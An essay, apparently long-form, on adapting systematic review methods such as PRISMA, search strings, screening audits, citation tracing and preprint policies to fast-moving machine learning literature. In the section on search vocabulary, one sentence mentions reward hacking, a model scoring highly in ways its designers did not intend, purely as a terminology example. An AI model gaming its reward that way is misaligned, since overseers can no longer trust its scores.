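# Can Systematic Review Methods Work for Machine Learning Research?

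## Systematic reviews and how machine learning research is published

A systematic review summarises research using a protocol, fixed in advance, for searching for, selecting, appraising and combining studies. Medical researchers developed the method over several decades so that a doctor choosing a treatment could draw on every trial of it, not only the ones an expert happened to remember. In a narrative review, which is an older and looser form, the author chooses sources by judgement, without a search that others could repeat.

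Machine learning has many narrative reviews, and some are very good, but a reader cannot tell what the author left out, or why. Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi (2025), in *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, complain that earlier surveys of their subject often fail to state how many papers they covered or over which years. One of those surveys was based on four papers that its authors had picked as "game changers".

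Shimmi and her co-authors applied explicit criteria instead, and kept 98 papers from 2018 to 2023. Their review appeared in June 2025, when the newest paper in it was about eighteen months old. That is a long time in this field. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *KnowMe Paper Radar* that in research on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), a newer technique can overtake an older one within a few months. Someone who has to choose a model, or decide whether a safety method works, needs a reliable and current summary, but the checks that make a review reliable take time. Whether the medical method can produce such summaries for machine learning depends on the purpose of each step and on how machine learning papers reach their readers.

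### The steps of a review

Suppose a team wants to know whether zinc lozenges shorten the common cold. (The trials and numbers here are invented.)

The team first defines its question by specifying the people (adults whose cold began within the past day), the treatment (zinc lozenges), the comparison (lozenges without zinc) and the outcome (days until the symptoms end). Medical reviewers call this PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Without it, the team could easily combine trials of treating colds with trials of preventing them, and the resulting average would not measure either effect.

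The team then writes a protocol that states which trials will count, which outcome matters most and how it will combine the numbers. It deposits the protocol in a public register before looking at any results. This makes it harder to change the rules to fit the findings. A team that believes zinc works might see a disappointing trial in teenagers and find a reason to exclude teenagers, but readers can compare the review with the dated protocol and see that the rule came after the result.

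The team turns its question into a search string, keywords joined by AND and OR, and runs it in several databases. It also checks trial registers and the reference lists of the papers it finds. Trials with striking results are easier to find because journals publish them more readily and other papers cite them more often, so a team that stopped at the first twenty trials it found would probably overestimate how well zinc works.

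Most of what a search returns is irrelevant. In screening, two people separately check each title and abstract against the criteria, then read the full text of the papers that pass, and compare their decisions. The second reader catches the first one's mistakes and biases. Frequent disagreement usually means the criteria are badly worded.

Data extraction means copying the numbers from each trial into a standard form, again preferably in duplicate. The second copy helps catch typing mistakes and wrong choices about which result to record. For example, a trial may report symptoms on days three, five and seven, and zinc may look good on only one of them. The team uses the measure specified in its protocol.

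Then the team appraises each trial for risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or reporting shifts its result away from the truth. Medical reviewers have published tools for this. Zinc tastes metallic, so participants may guess which lozenge they have, and those who think they are taking zinc may report feeling better sooner. Even a very large trial with that flaw can be wrong, and without an appraisal its size would give it the most influence.

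In the synthesis step, the team combines the trials' results. If the trials are similar enough, it can do this statistically, with a meta-analysis. In the simplest form, each trial *i* has an effect *y<sub>i</sub>* and a standard error *s<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how uncertain the effect is. The trial's weight is *w<sub>i</sub>* = 1/*s<sub>i</sub>*², and the combined effect is Σ*w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose one trial finds that zinc shortens colds by 1.0 day with a standard error of 0.5, and a smaller one finds 2.0 days with a standard error of 1.0. Their weights are 4 and 1, so the combined estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.0) / 5 = 1.2 days, with a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45. A plain average would give 1.5 days because it counts the weaker trial as much as the stronger one. Counting how many trials "worked", the usual informal alternative, is even worse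 because it ignores the size of the effects. If the trials disagree by more than chance would explain, the team looks for a cause, such as the dose, before it trusts any average.

Last, the team writes a report that includes the exact searches used, the trials that nearly qualified and the reasons for excluding them. A reader who suspects an error in any earlier step can then check for it.

### What PRISMA covers

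The usual standard for that report is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), which dates from 2009. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, which consists of a checklist of 27 items, some with sub-items, and a template for a flow diagram. Eleven of the items concern methods. Reviewers give the date they last searched each source and the full search strategy for every database, whereas one database was enough under the 2009 version. They also state how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently. Other items cover the protocol and any changes to it, the risk-of-bias assessments, the certainty of the evidence, funding, competing interests, and where readers can find the data and code.

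The flow diagram tracks the number of publications from the first search to the final set. For instance, *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2025) examined over 2,000 publications from Scopus and Google Scholar and ended with 103 studies.

To keep such counts straight, Page and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. A study is the investigation, a report is any document about it, and a record is the title or abstract of a report as listed in a database. A zinc trial with a register entry, a conference abstract and a journal article is one study with three reports. Their definition of a report explicitly includes preprints, which are papers made public before or without formal peer review. PRISMA itself therefore gives reviewers no reason to exclude preprints, the main format of machine learning research.

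PRISMA covers only how a review is reported. Page and colleagues state that it is "not intended to guide systematic review conduct" and that nobody should use it to grade a review's methods. A team could search one database with a poor search string, have one person screen the results, report all of this accurately, and still satisfy the checklist. AI researchers sometimes miss this distinction. Shimmi and colleagues correctly introduce PRISMA as a set of reporting guidelines, but in the next sentence call it a "widely adopted methodology for conducting surveys". Da Ros and colleagues more precisely say that they *report* their process under PRISMA.

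The companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, states that good reporting should let readers assess how far to trust a review and let others replicate or update it. The evidence that PRISMA helps is modest. Page and colleagues cite observational studies in which reviews that used the 2009 version were reported more completely, but more complete reporting does not necessarily mean more accurate conclusions.

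Two of the 27 items cover searching, but in little detail. PRISMA-S, an extension that Melissa Rethlefsen and colleagues published in 2021, expands them into 16. Reviewers name each database and the platform they used to search it, and copy out each search exactly as they ran it. They also report any citation tracing (finding papers through the references of known papers and through later papers that cite them), any people they contacted for unpublished work, whether a colleague checked the search strategy, and how they removed duplicates. The items on websites and personal contacts matter more in machine learning than in medicine, because much of the relevant material is outside the standard databases. Another extension, PRISMA-LSR, covers living systematic reviews, in which a team repeats the search and updates the review as new evidence appears.

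### The route into computer science

Systematic reviews reached computer science mainly through software engineering. Barbara Kitchenham of Keele University adapted medical guidance for software researchers in 2004. In 2007, she and Stuart Charters published a fuller version that computer scientists still follow, *Guidelines for Performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*. Unlike PRISMA, it explains how to carry out a review. It divides the work into planning, conducting and reporting, and covers the protocol, search, study selection, quality assessment, data extraction and synthesis.

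Kitchenham and Charters adapted the medical method for software engineering. They added a fifth part, context, to the four parts of a medical review question, because a technique that works on student exercises may fail in a company with millions of lines of old code. They allowed doctoral students working alone, who have no second screener, to have a supervisor check a sample of their decisions. Because software studies differ so much in design, they expected reviews to normally synthesize results in tables and prose, adding a statistical summary only where the data allow. They also described a less demanding kind of review, the mapping study, which sorts the literature on a broad topic into categories without trying to determine what works.

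That last option is still in use. Both of the AI reviews above have "systematic" in their titles, and much of each is classification. Shimmi and colleagues build a taxonomy of detection techniques, and Da Ros and colleagues sort their 103 studies by task, model architecture, dataset and field of application. These classifications are useful, but they are closer to a map than to the zinc review because they don't estimate how well something works.

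### How machine learning publishes

People typically read about a medical trial in a peer-reviewed journal article, but they usually read a machine learning paper as a preprint on arXiv, a free repository that has run since 1991 and now holds more than three million articles. Volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs on arXiv and meets basic standards, but they do not peer-review it. Other researchers can read, build on and cite the paper within days.

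Peer review comes later, mostly at conferences. The leading ones, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have one deadline a year for full papers and announce decisions some months afterwards. Acceptance is as prestigious as publication in a good journal is in medicine. But by the time decisions are announced, people interested in a paper have often read the preprint, which stays on arXiv even if every conference rejects the paper.

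Some of the most consequential results never go to a conference. Companies that build large models describe them in technical reports and blog posts, often under a team's name. Chen and colleagues, who built a tool for ranking new preprints, give such reports a bonus and let them drop more slowly in the rankings, on the grounds that they tend to remain references for longer. A reviewer who searched only journal and conference indexes would miss many of these reports.

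Two other habits set the field apart. Researchers can revise an arXiv paper at any time to add experiments or correct numbers, and the earlier versions stay online under their own version numbers. They also rely heavily on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, so results for a new method and its rivals can appear in one table. Medicine has no real counterpart to these benchmarks, since each trial usually recruits its own patients.

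The volume of papers is another difficulty. arXiv received 40,363 submissions across all fields in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Contaldi (2026) counted 19,618 computer science papers among the 39,267 papers that arXiv's public interface returned for the same month. That is almost exactly half, or about 650 computer science papers a day. The interface's total is slightly lower than the official one because of withdrawals and reclassification.

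Contaldi's count includes cross-lists, which are papers with a main subject elsewhere that also appear under computer science. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science articles and 15,395 cross-lists, so cross-lists made up a tenth of the total. If that proportion held in 2026, papers primarily in computer science were nearer 45% of the September submissions. As an experiment, Contaldi had an AI agent do the analysis and write the first draft, but the growth it found agrees well enough with other counts. It found that computer science grew 33% in January–September 2026 from a year earlier. Chen and colleagues, who counted only primary submissions and included October, found 36.5%.

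Machine learning is only part of that half. In September 2026, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence held 6,008 papers, the one for machine learning 5,730, and the one for computation and language, which includes much of the work on language models, 2,880. The categories overlap, so adding these figures would count some papers more than once. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the artificial intelligence category grew by about 47% a year. At that rate, the category would be nearly twice as busy at the end of an eighteen-month review as at the start.

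arXiv has tried to slow the flow. Since October 1, 2026 a submitter may send in only two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at a time, as Gault (2026) reported. (A separate arXiv rule restricts review articles in computer science.) Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. Among arXiv's reasons were thin papers, papers that AI tools had written, and "salami" papers, where researchers slice one study into several articles. The slicing is a particular nuisance for reviewers, because a meta-analysis that takes three slices for three studies counts the same evidence three times.

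Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge by, and the total might have been higher without the limit. But Contaldi's figures give some reason to doubt that a cap on individuals can do much. In mathematics, the only field he analysed this way, two-thirds of the past year's growth came from an increase in the number of distinct authors. The rest came from authors putting their names to more papers each and from smaller teams, as the average number of authors per paper fell from 2.33 in September 2025 to 2.09 a year later.

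Readers cope by taking shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' tool multiplies a paper's relevance to the reader's topic by the standing of its best-known author. In a test on 10,386 new papers, those with an author the tool could match to its catalogue of established researchers were twice as likely to reach the top tenth for early citations. This approach is close to the opposite of a systematic review, which selects studies by what they examined and how, regardless of who wrote them, though it may be a sensible way to choose casual reading. Early citations are also a doubtful test of quality here, since a famous name attracts citations by itself.

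### What medicine takes for granted

Medical reviewers can rely on several conditions that are not part of the review method's design. These conditions hold imperfectly even in medicine, and they may not hold at all in machine learning.

One assumption behind systematic reviews is that the thing under study stays the same. Zinc acetate is the same compound in trials from 1995 and 2015, so a reviewer can combine them and expect the result to apply to a lozenge bought today. A study of a language model tests one version of a product. The developer may change the model without changing its name, or withdraw it within a year or two, leaving the reviewer with evidence about a system that readers can no longer use.

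The search step of a systematic review relies on a manageable set of databases holding nearly all relevant studies. Medicine comes fairly close, thanks to Medline, Embase and especially trial registers, where researchers list a trial before they have its results. If a reviewer finds a registered trial but no publication, they know that something is missing. Machine learning has no general register of experiments. Its papers are spread over arXiv, conference proceedings and company websites, and there is usually no record of experiments that failed.

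Data extraction assumes that each paper has a final version. For most trials, this is the published article, although journals do correct and retract articles. A machine learning paper may exist as a first preprint, a fourth preprint and a conference paper, with different numbers in each, so two careful reviewers could extract different results from what they both regard as the same paper.

Finally, meta-analysis needs outcomes that mean the same thing from study to study. Shared benchmarks ought to make this easier than in medicine, but scores on the same benchmark measure different things if two teams give the model different instructions or a different number of attempts. Machine learning papers also often report a score without a measure of its precision, which Page and colleagues include in their definition of a result. In the zinc example, the standard errors determined how much weight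 each trial received. If the first trial had reported only "1.0 day shorter", the team would have had to work out the error from other figures in the paper, ask the researchers for it, or leave the trial out of the average.

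## Finding and screening the papers

Reviewers can only assess the papers they find, so a poor search damages every later step. In machine learning, they miss not only unpublished experiments but also papers freely available on arXiv, because no combination of keywords reliably separates the relevant papers from the thousands of others posted each month.

### Building and testing a search string

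Reviewers build a search string by splitting their question into concepts. They join the synonyms for each concept with OR, then join the concepts with AND. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that let people explore charts with the help of a language model. The reviewers searched seven databases for `visualization AND interact* AND ("large language model" OR LLM OR GPT OR transformer)`. The asterisk stands for any ending, so `interact*` matches both "interactive" and "interaction".

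A search returns more papers when it accepts more synonyms for a concept, and fewer when it requires more concepts. The first version of Brossier and colleagues' search also required a word for conversation, such as "dialogue" or "chatbot". They dropped this condition to miss fewer relevant papers, accepting that they would get more irrelevant ones. The search returned 353 records, or 240 without duplicates, and the final review covers 48 papers.

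Two measures describe this trade-off:

Sensitivity = relevant papers retrieved / all relevant papers

Precision = relevant papers retrieved / all papers retrieved

If 100 relevant papers exist, and a search returns 400 papers of which 80 are relevant, its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 20%. Low precision gives the team more irrelevant papers to screen, but low sensitivity is worse because neither the team nor its readers can see which papers the search missed.

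A team can work out precision once it has screened the results, but it can't calculate sensitivity directly, since nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Software engineers estimate it with a "quasi-gold standard", a set of relevant papers that they collect in some other way, for example by reading every title in a few conferences. They count how many of these papers the search string retrieves. In *On Using Network Science in Mining Developers Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2017), the first string found 34 of 50 known papers, a sensitivity of 68%. The reviewers looked at the 16 it had missed, added new terms, and found all 50 on the next run. In *The use of controlled vocabularies in requirements engineering activities* (2017), the team planned to accept any string that found at least 80% of a set supplied by an outside expert.

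The reviewers chose the new terms by studying the missed papers and then tested the terms on those same papers, which machine learning researchers would call testing on the training data. The jump from 68% to 100% is therefore weak evidence that the terms would find papers the reviewers had never seen.

Even a good search string often has low precision. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024), a review of deep learning for predicting how a program's settings affect its speed, reports a precision of 26% (8 relevant papers out of 31) in a test on five leading software engineering venues. Romao, Villamizar and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Management for Machine Learning*, used a broader string on Scopus and kept 10 of 1,104 papers, less than 1%.

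### Why machine learning resists search strings

Medline's indexers label articles with standard subject headings, so a doctor who searches for a heading also finds papers that use a different word for the same disease. Machine learning has no comparable system, and arXiv's categories are much too broad to serve as one.

The field's vocabulary also changes quickly. People who wrote about "pretrained language models" in 2020 were mostly writing about "large language models" by 2023, and many of them now write about "agents". A search string that uses only today's terms will miss older work on the same question. An idea can also have several names at the same time. When a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, some authors call it reward hacking and others call it specification gaming. A false statement by a model may be called a hallucination, a confabulation or a factuality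 error.

Other terms are too common. In AI safety, "alignment" means getting a model to act as people intend, but researchers also align images with captions, words with their translations, and one protein sequence with another. "Robust" can refer to resistance to attacks, to a branch of statistics, or be general praise for a paper's own results. Brossier and colleagues found that "visualization" brought in many machine learning papers that merely contained some visualizations.

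Abstracts often leave out the words a searcher expects, because authors write for colleagues who don't need them. For *Learning Software Bug Reports*, Long, Gong and colleagues (2025) searched for machine learning methods that analyse bug reports. Their search string required a term for bug reports and at least one of "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "data mining" or "information retrieval". They found that two of the most popular methods were convolutional networks and LSTMs, both kinds of neural network. The string would miss an abstract that named one of these but used none of the four broader terms. They also searched selected venues by hand, partly because they expected strings to miss topics without settled terminology.

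### Where to search, and whether a search can be repeated

No single database covers the field, and the ones with the best coverage are not always the ones that handle a long string well.

| Database | What it holds | Repeating a search |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, with abstracts | The website and the programming interface can give different results, but dated copies of the records exist |
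| DBLP | Computer science papers, without abstracts | Mostly a search of titles; dated copies exist |
| Scopus | Journals and proceedings from many publishers; the main search leaves out preprints | Handles long strings; requires a subscription |
| Web of Science | A more selective set of journals and proceedings; preprints are in a separate index | Results depend on what each institution has subscribed to |
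| Semantic Scholar | Published papers and arXiv preprints | Adding terms does not reliably narrow the results |
| OpenAlex | Published papers, preprints and much else | Handles long strings since 2026; a full copy is free |
| Google Scholar | The widest range, including theses and reports | Shows at most 1,000 results, which can vary from one run to the next |

Semantic Scholar covers accepted conference papers very well. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) reports that it had 99.3% of 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences. arXiv's coverage is weaker. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that about 80% of the 2022–2024 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the field's main conferences, have an arXiv identifier. A team that searched only arXiv could therefore miss about a fifth of these papers.

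Rejected papers are harder to find. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked up all 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and matched only 77.1% of them in Semantic Scholar. Most of the rest were rejected papers never posted on arXiv, though a few may have been in Semantic Scholar under a different title, since the matching relied on titles. ICLR's submissions stay public on its reviewing site, OpenReview, whether or not the conference accepts them. Systematic reviewers looking for disappointing results should therefore search OpenReview, which is a little like a medical trial register, although it covers only finished papers and a few venues.

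Scopus and Web of Science are the usual choices in other subjects, but they suit machine learning poorly. In a review by Kiyan Rezaee, examined in detail in the next part, 40% of the papers existed only as arXiv preprints. Even for ordinary software engineering reviews, *On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020) concludes that Scopus needs to be supplemented with other libraries or citation tracing. DBLP also leaves out some venues. One reason it gives is that a publisher doesn't provide usable records, and in rare cases its advisory board objects to a venue's quality.

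OpenAlex has recently become a more serious option. *New features and usage-based pricing* (Priem, 2026) announced wildcards, exact matching and much longer queries, and OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) states that the search now supports most of the syntax systematic reviewers use. *Catalyst Papers* still preferred Semantic Scholar because it indexes arXiv preprints directly.

Google Scholar finds many papers but is a bad main source. It returns at most 1,000 results, and the librarian aarontay points out in *Why EXACTLY is Google Scholar bad for evidence synthesis, systematic reviews?* that it also accepts only 256 characters per search, ignores brackets and has no official way to export results in bulk. The essay rejects some other common complaints, such as Google's secrecy about its ranking method, since Scopus keeps its method secret too. For aarontay, the essential requirement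 is a search that follows AND and OR strictly and gives the same results when repeated.

Very few published searches can be repeated with similar results. Li (2021), in *Stop Building Castles on a Swamp!*, tried to repeat the searches in 311 software engineering reviews. Only 133 had search strings that still worked in the databases they named, and only 39 gave enough detail to repeat the search with the same settings. Fifteen produced similar results, which Li defined as differing by less than a factor of ten. One team had found 234 papers in IEEE Xplore, an engineering library, but Li found only 21 with the same string. Li could not tell whether the team had made a mistake or the library had changed.

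Computer science shares this weakness with other fields. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rethlefsen and colleagues examined systematic reviews and found that only one gave every detail needed to reproduce its searches fully.

*On the Pragmatic Design of Literature Studies in Software Engineering* (2016) advises reviewers to record when they searched, and sees no other remedy for changing databases. Reviewers can now do better by downloading the records and searching the copy, since the same search string will return the same list from the same file, even years later. *Open Reproducible Publication Research* (2023) presents free software for this approach. The download is manageable for arXiv. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) used an April 2026 snapshot with 2.8 million arXiv records.

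### An audit of one search

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) draws on 186 papers to examine whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, graphs and molecules. Rezaee worked alone, did not register a protocol, and does not call the result a systematic review. But Rezaee also measured how well the search and screening worked, and reports the results in an appendix, which few reviews do.

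Rezaee divided the subject into 13 streams and wrote a search string for each. The string for tables combined terms for language models with terms such as "tabular" and "xgboost", and returned 2,027 records. Together, the searches returned 126,244 records, 116,781 from arXiv and 9,463 from DBLP. The gap between the databases was sometimes very large. The search for papers on how models learn from examples in their prompts returned 21,779 records from arXiv and 23 from DBLP, probably in large part because DBLP has no abstracts to search.

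Rezaee had discarded two earlier versions of the search. One was so narrow that it found none of the foundational papers on model architectures. The other was sensitive enough but returned about 865,000 records, which would take one person about seven years of full-time work to screen at one minute per abstract.

Rezaee tested the adopted version against the titles and abstracts of the review's own papers. It matched 145 of the 169 that had a retrievable abstract, a sensitivity of 85.8%. Most of the 24 it missed were either foundational architecture papers whose abstracts never mention language models, often because they predate the current interest in them, or papers that don't use the field's usual terms. Rezaee had found both kinds by citation tracing.

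The true sensitivity is probably lower, because Rezaee revised the string whenever it missed known papers and then reported its score on those same papers. The test also left out 17 papers that had no arXiv abstract. Including them would put the sensitivity between 78% (145/186), if the string missed them all, and 87%, if it found them all.

With no second person to compare screening decisions with, Rezaee applied a rule to 2,710 records and then tested the rule. An independent rater judged 120 records the rule had accepted and 120 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. Rezaee does not specify whether this rater was a person or a program. The rater's decisions matched the rule's on 76.7% of these records.

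Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. Here *p<sub>e</sub>* was 50%, because Rezaee had drawn equal numbers of accepted and rejected records. Kappa is therefore (0.767 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.53, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.53 moderate agreement.

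Kappa weights both kinds of error equally, but their consequences differ. Accepting an irrelevant paper wastes a reader's time, while rejecting a relevant one removes it from the review unless it is found another way. In the test sample, the rule kept 87.2% of the papers that the rater considered eligible. But rejected records made up half of that sample and less than a third of the full pool, so Rezaee reweighted the sample to match the pool and estimated a sensitivity of 93.8%. By this estimate, the rule wrongly rejected 77 eligible papers. The published percentages imply that the estimate is based on only 11 such papers in the sample, so the real number could easily be 50% higher or almost 50% lower.

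A relevant paper is included only if the search finds it and the screening keeps it. If the errors in the two steps are independent, about 80% of relevant papers are included (0.858 × 0.938 = 0.805). The assumption of independence makes little difference. In the worst case, no paper would fail both steps, so the losses would add up and leave 79.6%. In the best case, the screening would reject only papers that the search had already missed, leaving 85.8%. The optimistic test of the search string is a bigger reason to doubt the estimate.

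Even with a fifth of the papers lost, too many remained to manage. Rezaee could not retrieve all 126,244 records and took a random sample of 5,995 instead. After duplicates were removed, 5,431 remained, and 3,929 of these (66% of the original sample) passed screening. At that rate, the full search would leave about 83,000 papers to read in full, which would take one person another seven years at ten minutes each. The real number is probably smaller, since many papers appear in more than one stream and a sample reveals only some of the duplicates, but it would still be far more than a normal team could read.

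Those tens of thousands of papers are also far more than the 186 in the review. Reading in full would certainly eliminate many, but the rater in the screening test considered roughly five in eight of the accepted records eligible, so most of the selection must have depended on something other than the search and the screening rule. The audit shows that the string could find most of the papers Rezaee already had, but it can't show why the review used those papers and not others, which is the more important question for a reader worried about cherry-picking.

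### Citation tracing

Citation tracing follows the citations between papers, so it doesn't depend on guessing the right search terms. A team starts with papers it knows are relevant. It checks their reference lists for older work (backward tracing) and uses an index such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar to find later papers that cite them (forward tracing). It screens everything it finds with the same criteria as before. The team then repeats the process with any new relevant papers until it finds no more.

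Romao and colleagues, for example, found 10 relevant papers by searching Scopus and another 17 by tracing from those, so the search string alone would have found only 37% of their final set. They screened a little over 2,400 papers in total, roughly 1,300 of them from tracing, which gave tracing a slightly better yield than the database search. Tracing added so much partly because they searched only one database. Their figures also don't show how many of the 17 papers were missing from Scopus and how many were in Scopus but missed by the string.

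The papers Rezaee missed show why tracing citations works. A recent paper about language models and graphs normally cites the older papers that introduced neural networks for graphs, even though the abstracts share few words.

The main drawback of backward tracing is its bias toward frequently cited work. Suppose a team traces the references of 20 relevant papers, and each has a 20% chance of citing a certain famous paper. The chance that at least one cites it is 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%. For an obscure paper that each has a 1% chance of citing, the figure is only 18%. If researchers cite successes more often than failures, backward tracing will make a method look better than it is.

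Forward tracing partly corrects this, because it can find a new or neglected paper that nobody has cited, as long as that paper cites something in the starting set. But the citation index has to include the paper, and Semantic Scholar had no match for 8,270 of the ICLR submissions in *Catalyst Papers*. If two research communities don't cite each other, a team that starts with papers from one may also never reach the other. Forward tracing from a very famous paper, by contrast, can return tens of thousands of citing papers.

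### A workable procedure

To test its search string, a team could begin by collecting about 100 relevant papers without using the string. It might ask experts with different views, take papers from earlier surveys, and read all the titles from one year of a conference. The set should include older, rejected and rarely cited papers, because a string that finds famous papers may miss many of the others.

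The team then splits this seed set at random. It uses one half to choose search terms, perhaps with different strings for different years, and doesn't look at the other half until the string is ready to test. Running the string on a dated copy of arXiv's records makes the test easy to repeat. If the string finds 43 of 50 held-out papers, its estimated sensitivity is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 93%. If the team then revises the string, it needs new held-out papers for the next test.

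If a search returns too many papers to read, the team should narrow its question, because reading only the top few hundred hits would make the selection depend on the database's ranking. A random sample, like Rezaee's, is a good way to estimate how many relevant papers exist, but it won't find them all. *A Quality Assessment Instrument for Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2021) sensibly allows two people to screen a representative sample and, if they agree well, one of them to screen the rest. It also calls for at least one search method besides the database search.

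The team should trace citations from both the seed set and the search results, limiting forward tracing to papers specific to the question. They should also check OpenReview and the websites of the main AI companies by hand, because searches and citation tracing won't reliably find everything there.

The stopping rule belongs in the protocol, so that fatigue doesn't influence when the team stops reading. The simplest rule is to stop tracing when a full round finds no new relevant paper. A team that has to stop earlier can check a random sample of the unread papers. If none of 300 sampled papers is relevant, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unread papers are. With 40,000 papers unread, that could still mean missing up to about 400 relevant ones.

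The team keeps a dated log throughout. Besides the databases and exact search strings that PRISMA-S calls for, the log records whether the team used the website or the programming interface, which fields it searched and how many results it got. Each search should have its own date. Long and colleagues give a range, January 18 to December 27, 2023, during which their databases must have changed a great deal. The log should also list the identifiers of all the papers retrieved, so that others can recover the list even if the search no longer works. It is best kept in a permanent archive. Nine reviews in Li's sample had put search details in outside documents or on websites, and only one still had a working copy.

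## Admitting preprints and tracking their versions

The search described above returns both published papers and preprints, so the team's protocol must state whether to exclude preprints, treat them like any other paper, or admit them under extra conditions. The choice greatly affects which papers a machine learning review covers. In Rezaee's review, 40% of the papers existed only on arXiv, and a rule against preprints would have excluded them.

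The rule also has to separate preprints from the other files on arXiv. *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* quotes a draft from NISO, an American standards body, under which an article is a preprint only if its author posts it before a journal has accepted it. Researchers also upload papers to arXiv after acceptance, so a team that excludes "arXiv papers" will throw out some that have passed peer review. The rule should instead classify papers by whether a journal or conference has accepted them.

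### The case for each policy

The simplest policy is to exclude preprints. The review *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin et al., 2026) left them out to reduce risk, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers. The best argument for exclusion is that peer reviewers are independent experts who have read the whole paper, while the team doing a systematic review may have an hour or less for each one. Authors often correct mistakes before publication, so the published text should be a safer source of numbers. Language models have also made it easy to produce a plausible paper, which probably makes the average preprint worse.

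The argument for admitting every eligible preprint is that excluding preprints makes a review more vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency of journals and conferences to prefer striking results. Exclusion makes the review less current, because a preprint usually appears months before the published paper and tends to test newer models. It also leaves out most of the AI companies' technical reports.

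Other teams admit preprints under conditions. Brossier and colleagues found 78 papers on arXiv and kept three, which they marked with a symbol. They screened the preprints like other papers, then dropped those they considered below the usual standard of their field's journals and conferences. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review, replaces a preprint with its published version where one exists and otherwise attributes the preprint's claims to its authors instead of stating them as established. The case for admitting preprints under conditions is that a systematic review team appraises every study for bias anyway, so it can judge a preprint without relying on a conference's peer review.

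However, reviews can set stricter conditions for preprints than for published papers. Brossier and colleagues applied their extra quality test only to preprints, so a published paper with the same faults could have stayed in. Attributing a preprint's findings to its authors in the text warns readers, but it doesn't change the weight those findings carry in a meta-analysis.

### What COVID-19 trials showed

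*Open Science Practices in Systematic Reviews From 2014 to 2024* notes that researchers have studied the use of preprints in systematic reviews mainly in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors at that time could not wait for journals to publish results.

In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) followed 152 trial preprints posted during 2021. Journals had published 119 of them by October 2022, after a median of 186 days. In 65 of the 119 (55%), the preprint and the article differed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions. The result for the main outcome changed in 33 (28%), most often because the researchers had changed their statistical analysis. But most of these changes were tiny. Among the odds ratios that changed, the median ratio of new to old was 1.01. The conclusion changed in only two trials.

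*Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) found fewer changes. The preprint and article matched on every outcome for 81 of 109 trials. Nine trials had different numbers of patients or events in the two versions, which shifted an estimate slightly. Fourteen articles added an outcome that the preprint lacked, and six dropped one. One effect changed direction, but no conclusion changed.

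Davidson and colleagues found a lower rate partly because their test was narrower. They compared five outcomes, such as death within 28 days, while Bai and colleagues counted any change in the main result beyond rounding, even a change in a P value. Davidson and colleagues also left out 13 trials whose preprint gave interim results and whose article gave final ones. Numbers are especially likely to change in such cases, and there are many of them in machine learning.

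Preprints from the first months of the pandemic changed more. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) found significant changes in the results and abstract conclusions of 55% of 66 studies, according to Davidson and colleagues. They also cite a comparison in which the conclusions changed in 17.2% of COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of others, so figures from the pandemic may understate how stable preprints normally are.

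All these comparisons require a published article, so they leave out preprints that never became one. Bai and colleagues found that preprints with a low risk of bias reached journals at about three times the rate of those with a high risk, after adjusting for sample size. This is some of the best evidence for excluding preprints, because it suggests that journals reject some of the weakest trials or that their authors don't submit them. However, journals also publish many trials that don't have a low risk of bias. All 109 trials in Davidson and colleagues' comparison reached a journal, and only 13 had a low overall risk.

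### Whether preprints change the combined answer

Small changes in individual trials might still add up in a meta-analysis. *Integration of Various Types of Information in Living Systematic Reviews* (Davidson, 2024) examined 37 meta-analyses of COVID-19 drugs, which included 44 preprint trials and 70 journal trials in total. For each, Davidson divided the odds ratio from the preprints by the one from the journal articles, so a result below 1 means the preprints made the drug look better. The overall ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.09.

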